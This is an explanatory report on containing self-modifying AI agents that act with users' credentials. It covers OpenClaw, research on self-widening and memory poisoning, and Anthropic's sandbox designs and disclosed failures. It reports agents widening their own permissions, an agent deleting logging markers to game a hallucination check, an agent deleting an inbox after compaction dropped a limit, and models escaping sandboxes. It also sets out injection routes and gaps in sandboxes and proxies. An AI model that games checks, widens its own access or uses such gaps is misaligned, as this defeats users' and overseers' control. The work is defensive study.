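# Containing self-modifying AI agents that act with a user's credentials

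## What are self-modifying agents with delegated credentials, and which controls apply to them?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out with a software tool and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Many agents can also change the files that guide them by rewriting their instructions, adding to their memory, installing new skills and sometimes editing the settings or code of the program that runs them. An agent that works for a particular person usually also holds that person's logins, because it needs them to read the person's mail or change the calendar.

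A self-modifying agent with delegated credentials can edit its own limits and acts under a user's login. It runs under the same controls that security engineers applied to programs long before agents existed. They run the program in a sandbox, require a person's approval before it acts, or have the service that receives its requests refuse any it isn't authorized to make. Each of these controls is harder to enforce on an agent that can change its own limits and use someone else's access.

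### The assistant and its files

OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Within months it was among the ten most-starred projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026). For example, a user might run OpenClaw on her own laptop and write to it through a messaging app. It reads and answers her mail, keeps her calendar, runs commands on the laptop and can edit its own instruction files.

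Suppose she asks it to move Thursday's dentist appointment. A long-running process called the gateway receives the message. OpenClaw collects the chat history, the relevant memory and the descriptions of the available tools, and combines them with her request in one prompt. The model answers with structured text that names a tool, perhaps the calendar, and the arguments for it. OpenClaw parses that text, runs the tool, appends the output to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a maximum number of steps.

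The harness is the program around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and enforces its settings. The model only produces text, and nothing happens to the calendar until the harness acts on that text. This makes the harness a natural place for a check.

The model retains nothing of the conversation between sessions, but the agent has persistent state, meaning files that outlast a session and shape later ones. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists these files. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions and SOUL.md holds persona, tone and boundaries; the harness loads both at the start of every session. MEMORY.md holds long-term facts and decisions. A skills folder holds written descriptions of how to do a job with the available tools, sometimes with programs attached. A skill in this folder takes precedence over a built-in skill of the same name, so an agent that can write to the folder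 can replace built-in skills. Settings, credentials and session records are stored in a separate directory.

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* contains both limits on the agent and permission for the agent to edit the file. Its "Boundaries" section includes a rule against leaking private things into shared spaces. The line "This file is yours to evolve" appears near the end, with a request to inform the user of any change.

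Self-modification is any change that an agent makes to its own persistent state or harness code. Most of it is harmless and useful, such as the assistant noting that its user prefers short replies. Self-widening is self-modification that loosens the agent's limits, such as the assistant deleting the rule about private things. Researchers have begun to measure how often agents do this and under what pressure.

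### The credentials it holds

A delegated credential is a token, key or signed-in session that lets the agent act on a user's account. The agent may hold several kinds at once.

| Credential | What it is | What the assistant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-in browser session | A browser profile that still holds the user's logins to websites | Open those sites as the user, read what she can read, and post, buy or change settings there |
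| OAuth token | A string that a service issues after the user clicks to allow access | Call the service from a program within the permissions she approved, such as reading and sending mail |
| API key | A secret string that a service ties to an account | Use the service in the account's name and often at its expense; the language model itself usually needs one |
| SSH key | A private key for logging in to other computers | Run commands on a server, or upload code to a repository that accepts the key |

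The browser session is the broadest of these in everyday use, because it covers every account the user is signed in to. OpenClaw offers an isolated browser profile for the agent and another that attaches to the user's real Chrome session. If a profile already has logged-in sessions, according to OpenClaw's *Browser control risks*, the model can access all of those accounts and their data. The agent can also read any plaintext key stored in a file it can access. OpenClaw can keep secrets out of its settings files, but users must opt in for each credential.

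A user's delegated authority is what she has allowed the agent to do, which rarely matches what the credential permits and may be much less. She may want the agent to answer a client's question, but the mail token also lets it send her whole archive to a stranger. Messaging has the same gap. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with the message tool can by default send across conversations and chat services. The size of the gap depends on the token's format and how narrowly the service can restrict its permissions.

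### Sandbox, permission prompt and access control

A sandbox is a boundary, set by the operating system or a virtual machine, on the files, processes and network that a program can reach. OpenClaw can run the assistant's tools in a container, an isolated environment on the same computer. The default container has no network access, a read-only system disk and no administrator rights. The user can give it more access, for instance by making one of her folders visible inside it. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, however, sandboxing is off by default, and commands run directly on the user's machine without prompts.

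A permission prompt determines whether a person agrees to an action. When approvals are switched on, OpenClaw holds a command until the user allows it once, allows it always or denies it. If a prompt is required but no companion app is available to show it, OpenClaw denies the command by default. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes approvals as guardrails for the operator's intent. It recommends sandboxing and host isolation where a user needs a strong boundary, because the approval check does not model everything a command may load and run.

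Access control determines whether a service accepts a request. The mail provider, for example, checks the credential and what that account may do. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) represents such rules as a graph whose nodes are users, tools, files and services. An arrow from one node to another means that the first may access or influence the second. User A has an arrow to her own calendar but not to user B's. The agent is also a node, and its arrows let it reach resources on behalf of logged-in users. An outside service makes the access decision on its provider's computers, so no edit to a file on the laptop can change it. However, a signed-in session that can change the account's sharing settings can bypass this protection.

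All three controls are based on least privilege, the old principle that each program should get only the access its job requires. Pirch and colleagues give the example of a weather skill, which doesn't need access to private mail. The principle is hard to apply to a personal assistant because its job changes with every message. An assistant with enough access for everything the user might ask this month has more than it needs for almost any single request.

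A limit also needs an enforcement point, which is code outside the model that checks each action and can refuse it. The rule about private things in SOUL.md has none. It enters the prompt as text, and Pirch and colleagues point out that later text in the same prompt can override it. OpenClaw's tool policy, a list of the tools that the model may call, is an enforcement point because the harness refuses any call to a forbidden tool. However, according to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, the policy works by tool name and does not inspect what a shell command does. Forbidding the file-editing tool therefore does not make files read-only if the shell is still available.

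Every enforcement point depends on a trusted core, the code and people that must behave correctly for a containment guarantee to hold (operating-system researchers call the code part the trusted computing base). For the assistant's local limits, this core includes the laptop's operating system, the gateway, the user herself and, if she has switched it on, the sandbox software. Pirch and colleagues want the core to be small, because engineers must audit and protect all of it, and they want the model outside it. They compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system and the harness to the kernel, which stays in control whatever users do. Many OpenClaw-type agents lack this separation, because output handling, tool execution, memory and file access all share one level of trust.

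### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection, in which an agent reads text as data but follows it as an instruction, is the main reason for keeping the model out of the trusted core. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise a web page. Hidden text on the page orders it to do something else, such as disclose what else is in its context, and once the agent follows that order, it is no longer acting on the user's request. Anyone who knows the email address an assistant reads from can send it such text.

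A filter that blocks every instruction found in data would also block tasks the user wants done, such as working through a colleague's list of chores that the user has forwarded. An order to delete a file can be worded identically in an attack and in a legitimate clean-up. Siu and colleagues therefore define indirect prompt injection by its context. It occurs when the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

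An agent in this position is a confused deputy, a program that uses authority from one party on a target chosen by another. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users ran it on their own programs and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the language and wrote them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX, its home directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. One day a user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the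 write because of the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there, and the name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse only the billing file, but then it would need a new exception for each sensitive file added later. The output code was correct until the compiler received its licence.

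According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user and the licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. The licence gave it ambient authority, which applies to every request a program makes, whatever prompted the request. A signed-in browser also has ambient authority, because it sends the login with each request to the site, no matter why the agent made it.

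Tymshare tried a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use before opening a file, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capability tokens (he calls them capabilities), which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for her own output file, the compiler would hold a separate token for the statistics file, and a file name alone would not open a file.

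*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) formally defines a privilege as a pair (*o*, *r*), an operation on a resource. A confused deputy occurs when a user *U* lacks (*o*, *r*), a deputy *D* has it, *U* sends *D* a request, and *D* carries out (*o*, *r*) as a consequence. For the assistant, *U* is the sender of a malicious email, *D* is the assistant, and (*o*, *r*) might be forwarding the user's mailbox. These conditions alone are too broad. The compiler's harmless writing of statistics meets all of them, because the user had no right to that file either and her request caused the write. It differs from the email attack in who picked the target, and Gallo later adds that element to the definition.

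The assistant is in a worse position than the compiler because a Tymshare user could supply only a file name, in a field meant for file names, while the sender of an email can supply a whole course of action in the same stream of text as the user's own requests. Hardy's first repair would also work poorly for the assistant, because it would rely on the model to declare whose authority it was acting on after the email had misled it.

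### Two difficulties

An agent may be able to edit the file that stores its own limits. OpenClaw keeps its settings, including whether to use a sandbox, in one file on the user's machine and its approval rules in another. By default, the assistant's shell commands also run on that machine, ordinarily with the same file permissions as the process that launched them. The maintainers advise treating anyone who can modify the settings as a trusted operator, and on the same page they advise assuming that the model can be manipulated. These two pieces of advice conflict when the assistant can write its own settings, because it then counts as a trusted operator even though strangers can reach it by email. An advisory in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, records that a manipulated model could once save unsafe OpenClaw settings that survived a restart.

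An edit to SOUL.md changes what the model reads, and so what it is likely to choose, but leaves every enforcement point unchanged, whereas an edit to the settings can remove one. A sandbox that leaves the settings outside protects them from commands run inside, but the instruction files often have to be inside because the agent needs them for its work. In NVIDIA's sandboxed version of OpenClaw, the instruction and memory files are in a writable area of the sandbox that survives a restart, according to NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*.

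The other difficulty is that a misused credential is still valid. When a malicious email leads the assistant to forward the mailbox, the mail provider receives a well-formed request with a genuine token from the usual machine. Some tokens work only for a program that also holds a particular key. This hinders thieves, but here the assistant is the rightful holder of both. As Gallo argues, binding a token to a key shows who is presenting it, but not whether this use follows from anything the user asked for.

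Siu and colleagues list what a full decision would require: the user's request, the actions so far, the agent's memory, the state of the outside systems, the set of sources that have proved their identity, and the permission graph. The mail provider has its own permission rules and the state of the mailbox, but normally not the user's request or the session history. The harness has the request and the history, but which piece of text caused an action still has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network.

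The two difficulties can also combine. Wang and colleagues note that a false rule in an agent's memory can keep influencing it long after the original source is gone. An email only has to get the assistant to save such a rule once. In later sessions, the rule loads as part of the assistant's own memory, the email is no longer in the prompt, and the assistant's resulting requests carry the user's valid credentials.

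## How do agents change their own limits?

An agent can change its own limits by editing its settings, instructions, memory, skills, or harness code. Nearly all of these edits survive a restart because they change files on disk. They differ in how soon they take effect and whether any program checks them first.

### Settings, instructions and skills

According to OpenClaw's *Config hot reload*, the gateway watches the settings file and applies most changes while the assistant is running. The timing depends on the setting. OpenClaw documents that a new policy on commands for paired devices, such as the user's phone, reaches connected devices at once, while a new choice of terminal shell applies only to terminals opened afterwards. A restart applies the saved file in full.

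The gateway checks an edit before applying it. It rejects a file that doesn't fit the expected format, and it blocks writes that look like accidents, such as one that shrinks the file by more than half. These checks don't catch permissive settings, because a file that leaves sandboxing off, for example, is still valid. OpenClaw also keeps a "last-known-good" copy of the settings after each successful start, and a valid but permissive file can become that copy.

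Edits to AGENTS.md, SOUL.md or MEMORY.md usually take effect in the next session and last until someone changes the files again. No program checks whether a new line in these files loosens a rule.

A skill takes effect the next time the agent uses it, and it stays in the skills folder until someone deletes it. The model reads the skill's written description, but any attached script runs on the computer, often without the model reading the code. Many skills come from strangers. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes the security firm Koi Security's audit of ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills. The audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, about 12%, and later reporting put the number of malicious skills at 1,184 as the investigation widened.

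### Agents that rewrite their own harness

A running program normally keeps the code it loaded when it started, so an edit to the harness takes effect at the next start and lasts from then on. A few research agents change their code without restarting. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), *Gödel Agent* patches its own program in memory while it runs. Such a patch disappears when the process ends unless the agent also saves it.

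The best-known early example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can use a shell and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads its test logs, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the resulting agent and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the test problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues,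 up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Most of the changes were ordinary engineering, such as a tool that replaces one passage of a file instead of overwriting the whole file. The agents could not change the model's weights, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. They ran in sandboxes with time limits and limited network access, and worked on benchmark problems, not on real users' email.

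A more worrying result came from a side experiment on a model that sometimes invented the results of tool calls it had never made. To catch this, the researchers had the agent's code log special markers whenever it made a real call, and a scoring function looked for those markers in the model's text. They hid the scoring function from the agents and told them not to change the markers. One agent removed the code that logged the markers and got a perfect score, although the model still invented tool results. The agent could do this without access to the scoring function because it could edit the code that produced the markers.

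Later systems let the agent edit more of its own program. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns test results into an instruction for the next edit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable too in *Hyperagents*, and their agents improved at tasks other than coding. The median score for predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0.0 to 0.710, though the first agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. The agents could not change the tests or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

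*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) started with a 49-line harness and let the model running on it rewrite any part of it. A fixed interface outside the harness called the model, executed its commands and recorded each run. A new version took effect in the next round if it passed a few engineering checks: the edit had to touch only the harness, change more than the agent's notes and stay within a limit on added lines, and the new version had to complete a trial run. None of these checks concerned what the new harness permits. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness grew to 430 lines in five rounds and gained about 5 points on average across five benchmarks, which put it level with Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. The harness that the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna wrote for itself scored below the one it started with.

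One feature that emerged in these runs was history compaction, which shortens the conversation when it grows too long and can remove a limit in the process. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenClaw user who had told the agent not to delete any emails. During a long job, compaction dropped that instruction from the prompt, and the agent deleted the entire inbox. An agent that adds compaction to its own harness to score better could therefore weaken any limit that exists only in the conversation, without editing any rules.

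Self-modification can also tighten limits. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of such systems, one of the most productive edits is a rule that stops the agent from finishing a task before it has verified the work. Agents can improve even when their edits are restricted. *Self-Harness* (2026) let models make only bounded edits to declared parts of the harness and accepted an edit only after testing it. Pass rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

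An agent's own reasons for a change are weak evidence that the change is needed. In *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on 30 software issues and had it review its sessions and propose changes to its harness. Most of its 125 proposals referred to something that had happened in the session, but 18 of the 43 about linting (automated checks for errors and style) recommended a practice regardless of what had happened.

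### Self-widening on ordinary requests

A personal assistant may widen its limits simply because a setting blocks what the user asked for. *What May an Agent Change About Itself?* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) begins with such a case. An agent needed to create a file for its user, but its settings did not let it write in the home directory. It added that whole directory to its own list of permitted locations, saved the file there, and kept the wider permission afterward.

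The agent could do this because its runtime gives every agent a tool for editing its own settings, even an agent with no access to files or a shell. The tool changes one field at a time, without asking the user to confirm, and the change takes effect at the next start. Hossain and Mahmud divide the fields into three classes:

- **Capability** fields determine what the agent can do, such as which tools and schedules it has. The agent may change these when asked.
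- **Scope** fields determine where the agent may act and who may reach it. The agent may not change these.
- **Gate** fields control the mechanism that enforces the limits. The agent may not change these either.

The six protected fields consist of four scope fields and two gate fields. The scope fields are the directories the agent may write to, the list of people who may message it, the network address where it accepts requests, and the name of the variable that holds its access token. The gate fields are the list of forbidden commands and a switch that controls writes after the agent has read untrusted content.

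The test of self-widening used eighteen requests. Six asked for an outcome that a protected change would achieve, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, without naming the setting. Another six asked for the protected change directly, and six controls asked for legitimate capability changes. Every request gave the agent permission to change its settings, because the model had changed nothing in pilot runs without that permission.

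Hossain and Mahmud tested GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off, and Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. Luna received each request six times in most arms of the experiment, and Llama received each once. Hossain and Mahmud call Luna their frontier model, but Xu treats it as the weaker of the two GPT-5.6 models, so its results may not hold for the strongest systems.

Some arms had no protection, some had a prohibition in the agent's instructions, and two had what Hossain and Mahmud call a containment floor, which is a check in the settings tool. One of those two arms used neutral tool descriptions, and the other used the runtime's real descriptions, which name the protected fields. The table gives Luna's results.

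| Arm | Protected value saved: outcome requests | Protected value saved: direct requests | Legitimate changes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 21 of 36 |
| Prompt names the fields | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Prompt names the effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Prompt names both | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Floor, neutral descriptions | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 35 |
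| Floor, real descriptions | 0 of 35 | 0 of 36 | 20 of 32 |

With no protection, Luna saved a protected value in 25 of 72 cases (35%), and Llama did so in 7 of 12. On the wifi request, Luna opened the agent to other machines on the network in 5 of 6 attempts. Luna saved no protected value in 24 passes of the file request, so the incident with the home directory did not recur. In every outcome request where a model widened a limit, the change delivered what the user had literally asked for, so Hossain and Mahmud describe these cases as compliance rather than initiative.

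Each of the two written prohibitions stopped one kind of request but not the other. A prompt that listed the six field names stopped every direct request, since those requests used the same names, but had no measurable effect on requests that described only a goal. A prompt that described the forbidden effects, such as wider network reach, stopped every goal request but let direct requests through at about the usual rate. Luna seems to have checked the prohibition against the words of the request rather than against the change it was about to make. Combining the two prompts helped, but 4 protected values were still saved in 36 cases, compared with 12 in the same run with no prompt.

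### A check at the moment of writing

The floor checks the change itself, so the wording of a request doesn't affect it. When the model calls the settings tool, code in the tool checks which field the call would change. It also checks the whole new value, because a protected field can sit inside a larger block of settings. Hossain and Mahmud freeze five of the six fields, refusing even stricter values, because the tool can't always tell whether a new list or address is wider than the old one. For the sixth, the untrusted-content switch, the floor refuses only the value that turns the protection off.

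The floor also stops the agent from widening its limits when the owner asks, because the tool receives text from a conversation and nothing in that text proves who wrote it. If the agent could edit the list of people allowed to message it, a stranger's message could persuade it to add the stranger. To widen a limit, the owner has to edit the settings file directly.

In the two arms with the floor, the two models attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 test cases and saved none. The abstract calls all 167 cases "protected writes", although the model never attempted one in 102 of them. The code guarantees that no protected change is saved, because the tool never saves a change that it refuses. The 65 attempts are more informative, since they show that the models did try changes that the floor had to refuse. Luna completed legitimate changes about as often with the floor as without it.

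Hossain and Mahmud then looked for ways around the floor. They ran seventeen candidate changes through the tool without a model. The tool refused nine and saved eight. Of those eight, only enabling or permitting a shell opened a way to loosen a limit. They also gave Luna seventeen requests designed to find gaps, some followed by a message that rejected its refusal and insisted on the outcome. Without protection, Luna saved a protected value in 31 of 51 cases. With the floor, it attempted a protected change in 33 of 98 cases and saved none.

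The shell is a serious gap. An agent with a shell can rewrite the settings file without using the settings tool, and the floor permits the capability change that enables the shell. An agent could therefore enable a shell in one session and loosen its limits after the next start. Hossain and Mahmud argue that any capability that opens a route to a protected field should count as scope, but their shipped floor does not apply that rule to the shell. Another remedy would be to repeat the check whenever the runtime loads its settings, but they have not built this. OpenClaw runs shell commands on the user's machine by default, so a floor inside a settings tool would not be enough there on its own.

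The effective sample is also closer to six than to 36, because each type of request has only six wordings and repeated passes of one wording tend to give the same result. The contrast between the field and effect prompts is large and appeared in both of Luna's runs, but the result for the combined prompt comes from a single run.

### Changes that an attacker plants

In those tests, the user wanted the outcome, and the danger was that a limit stayed loose after the job was done. An attacker can instead get the agent to save a change meant to cause harm later, which security researchers call poisoning of persistent state. Such a change may leave every formal limit in place and alter only what the agent treats as true or whom it trusts.

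Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested this on a live OpenClaw assistant with access to Gmail, local files and the payment service Stripe (in test mode). They divide persistent state into capability (skills), identity (the instruction files and the owner's profile) and knowledge (memory). Hossain and Mahmud use "capability" more broadly, to include built-in tools and schedules as well.

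Most attacks had two stages. In one session, the attacker's text got the agent to save something false, or the researchers installed a malicious skill. In a later session, an ordinary-sounding request triggered the harm. For example, after a false memory described bulk refunds as routine, someone mentioned the usual refunds and the agent issued them without asking. In another case, a planted entry in the owner's profile listed the attacker's server as a backup location, and the agent uploaded credentials there.

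The researchers used twelve harmful outcomes and four models, and ran each case five times. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation, so any question or delay counted as a defence. The table gives the success rates.

| Poisoned state | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
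| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

Poisoning raised the attacks' average success rate from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%, depending on the kind of state poisoned. Agents running on the four models saved between 87.5% and 100% of the false memories. The test program sent its prompts over Telegram, so these rates apply to an attacker whose text already reaches the agent as a message. They don't show how often text in a stranger's email would reach the agent that way.

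A more cautious model offered little protection against malicious code. With Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded in 3.3% of cases when they were in a skill's written description and in 100% when they were in a script. The script ran outside the model's reasoning, so the model's judgement had no effect on it.

The same gap weakened the defences that Wang, Tu and colleagues tried on Sonnet 4.5. The best was a security skill with a checklist for the agent to follow before acting. It cut the attack success rate to 17.5% for poisoned knowledge and 9.2% for poisoned identity, but only to 63.8% for poisoned capability. The skill also had to be loaded at the start of the session, because the agent did not load it on its own.

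They then tried to protect the knowledge and identity files by instructing the agent to be careful with them and wait for the owner's approval before writing to them. Nothing outside the model enforced this instruction. On average, the share of malicious changes that the agents saved fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. The share of legitimate updates they saved, such as a note of a contact's details, fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. Sonnet 4.5 saved a slightly larger share of the malicious changes (16.8%) than of the legitimate ones (13.2%). Some of the missing updates may only have been waiting for approval, but a memory is much less useful if the assistant has to ask before saving every note.

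The floor had no comparable drawback because it froze six named fields that an agent seldom has good reason to change. Memory has no such fields, and a false refund habit and a true one are both plain sentences in MEMORY.md, so no check on the form of the text can distinguish them.

Code can, however, check where the text came from. The runtime that Hossain and Mahmud studied saves conversations for the agent to search later, but leaves out tool output and any reply the agent wrote after reading untrusted content. They tested these rules on a conversation in which a web page had carried an attacker's instruction. When the runtime saved everything, the instruction turned up in all three test searches. When it left out only tool output, the instruction turned up in one, because the agent had quoted it in a reply. With both rules, it turned up in none. The rules do not cover the user's own messages,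 so a false claim that a user pastes into the chat still enters the agent's memory.

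## What does a sandbox stop, and what gets through it?

A sandbox stops an agent from reaching files, programs and network addresses outside a boundary, regardless of why it tries. It cannot stop the agent from misusing what is inside the boundary, and it gives little protection if a program outside later runs something the agent wrote. A capable model may also break the boundary.

### Four kinds of boundary

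A coding agent has to run the code it writes, so checks in the harness are not enough. The harness can inspect a command before it starts. But NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says that the harness cannot monitor the program once it is running, and that attackers often use a permitted tool to call a forbidden one. The operating system handles every file access and network connection, so a rule enforced there also covers programs that the harness did not inspect.

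A process sandbox uses the kernel, the core of the operating system, to restrict one process and everything it starts. Claude Code does this with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command can by default read almost the whole computer but write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added.

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but the program still runs on the host computer's kernel. It can escape through a flaw in that kernel or a careless setting that exposes a sensitive folder. A hardened container such as gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the agent's code and the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. NVIDIA recommends full virtualization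 for agents and considers gVisor better than a plain container but possibly weaker than a virtual machine.

Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can reach the network only through an egress proxy, which runs outside the sandbox and checks each destination against a list of allowed domains. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presented file and network isolation as a pair. Each depends on the other, because an agent with open network access could send out any key it can read, and an agent that can write anywhere could alter the system to get network access.

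| Boundary | What enforces it | What has to behave correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel | The kernel, the rules, and the harness that applies them |
| Plain container | The host's kernel | The kernel, and the settings that expose folders and privileges |
| gVisor container | A second kernel that runs as a program | That kernel, the host's kernel beneath it, and the same settings |
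| Virtual machine | A hypervisor | The hypervisor, and whatever shares folders with the host |
| Egress proxy | A program on the only route out | The proxy, and every service on its list |

By default, Claude Code's proxy relies on the hostname a program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic, so a program that misstates its destination may get past the proxy.

In Claude Code, the harness belongs to the trusted core because it decides which commands to sandbox. The sandbox covers only shell commands. The file tools run outside it, as do MCP servers (separate programs that give an agent extra tools) and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments). By default, the sandbox is off, and if a user turns it on but it can't start, commands run without it. When a command fails in the sandbox, the model may retry it outside, and a rule that already allows the command also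 approves the retry. Users can turn off these retries.

As part of file isolation, the sandbox protects the settings that control it by blocking writes to Claude Code's settings, skills and hooks, even inside the project folder. Anthropic's documentation warns that if the user turns file isolation off and lets sandboxed commands run without approval, a command can edit the settings and widen its own access for the next run.

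Direct attacks on the boundary have also succeeded. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found that models could escape from containers with deliberately planted weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so well that the public test can no longer measure improvement. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal security evaluation got past their isolation, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

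### Three arrangements and their credentials

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its three main agent products, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains the choices.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Anyone using the chat website | Software developers | Office workers |
| Where the agent's code runs | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | The developer's computer, in a process sandbox if she turns it on | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
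| Files within reach | Those in the session's container | With the sandbox on, the project folder for writing and most of the computer for reading | The folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder |
| The user's local credentials | On her own computer, out of reach | On the same computer, readable by default | In the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine |

The claude.ai container lasts for one session, so a file that an attacker plants in it disappears before the next one. The container has no access to the user's own files, which limits both the harm the agent can do and the work it can take on.

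Claude Code needs access to the developer's files and tools to be useful. At first, it could read freely but had to ask the developer to approve each write, shell command and network connection. Adding a process sandbox cut these permission prompts by 84%, because commands inside the sandbox could run without approval. Those commands can still read the developer's credentials unless she names each file or variable she wants to protect, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block.

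Cowork's users often can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic chose a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement. The host computer's passwords and keys stay in its keychain, the operating system's credential store. The virtual machine receives a session token with narrower rights than the user's, and Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own credentials.

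In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no component outside could grant it an exception. Any failure during the machine's startup made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution inside, so Claude could still help with the fault when the machine failed. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls the code's access to files and the network.

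Local MCP servers also moved to the host. This is a larger exception, because these servers can act on the agent's requests without the virtual machine's limits. Anthropic treats them like any other software the user chooses to install, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

The settings folder and the user's files, which persist between sessions, are also visible inside Cowork's boundary. Anthropic expects products to need classifiers that check such places for saved injections at startup.

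Other arrangements keep more credentials outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes Claude Code's cloud sessions, where a separate proxy holds the user's GitHub token and issues narrower credentials to the virtual machine. Anthropic's deployment guide describes a proxy that adds an API key to each request after it leaves the agent's environment. The agent can't leak the key because it never sees it, but it can still make requests that use the key.

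### Failures that Anthropic disclosed

Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in what it did before asking. In the clearest case, Claude Code first read the project's settings, which could name a hook to run at startup. A stranger who wrote those settings could therefore run code on a developer's computer before she had agreed to trust the folder. The model played no part in this, so better judgement by the model would not have helped. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings or running anything from them.

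In February 2026, in a controlled exercise, a member of an internal red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses) tricked an employee into running a prompt that looked like routine work. A request to send cloud credentials to an outside address was hidden among its steps. Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result does not show how often such tricks work in general. Defences inside the model had little to detect because they treat the user's words as evidence of what she wants, and here the harmful request came from the user.

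Anthropic concludes that only controls in the environment could have stopped this attack, with an egress control to block the upload and a file boundary to hide the credentials. Under Claude Code's current defaults, credential files stay readable even after a user turns the sandbox on, unless she also blocks them. A connection to a new domain may bring up a prompt, but a user who has already accepted the attacker's story might approve that too.

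In the third failure, data left through a permitted destination. Anthropic wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Cowork's proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own API, the interface through which programs use its services, because the product cannot work without it. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload the user's other files to the API under an attacker's key. The proxy checked the domain, found it on the allowed list and let the upload through to the attacker's account.

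A single domain can offer many functions. Cowork needed to send prompts to the model, but the domain it used for this also accepted file uploads to any Anthropic account, so allowing the domain allowed both. Anthropic now treats each entry on a domain allowlist as permission for everything a program can do at that domain, which is far broader than the permission a capability token grants.

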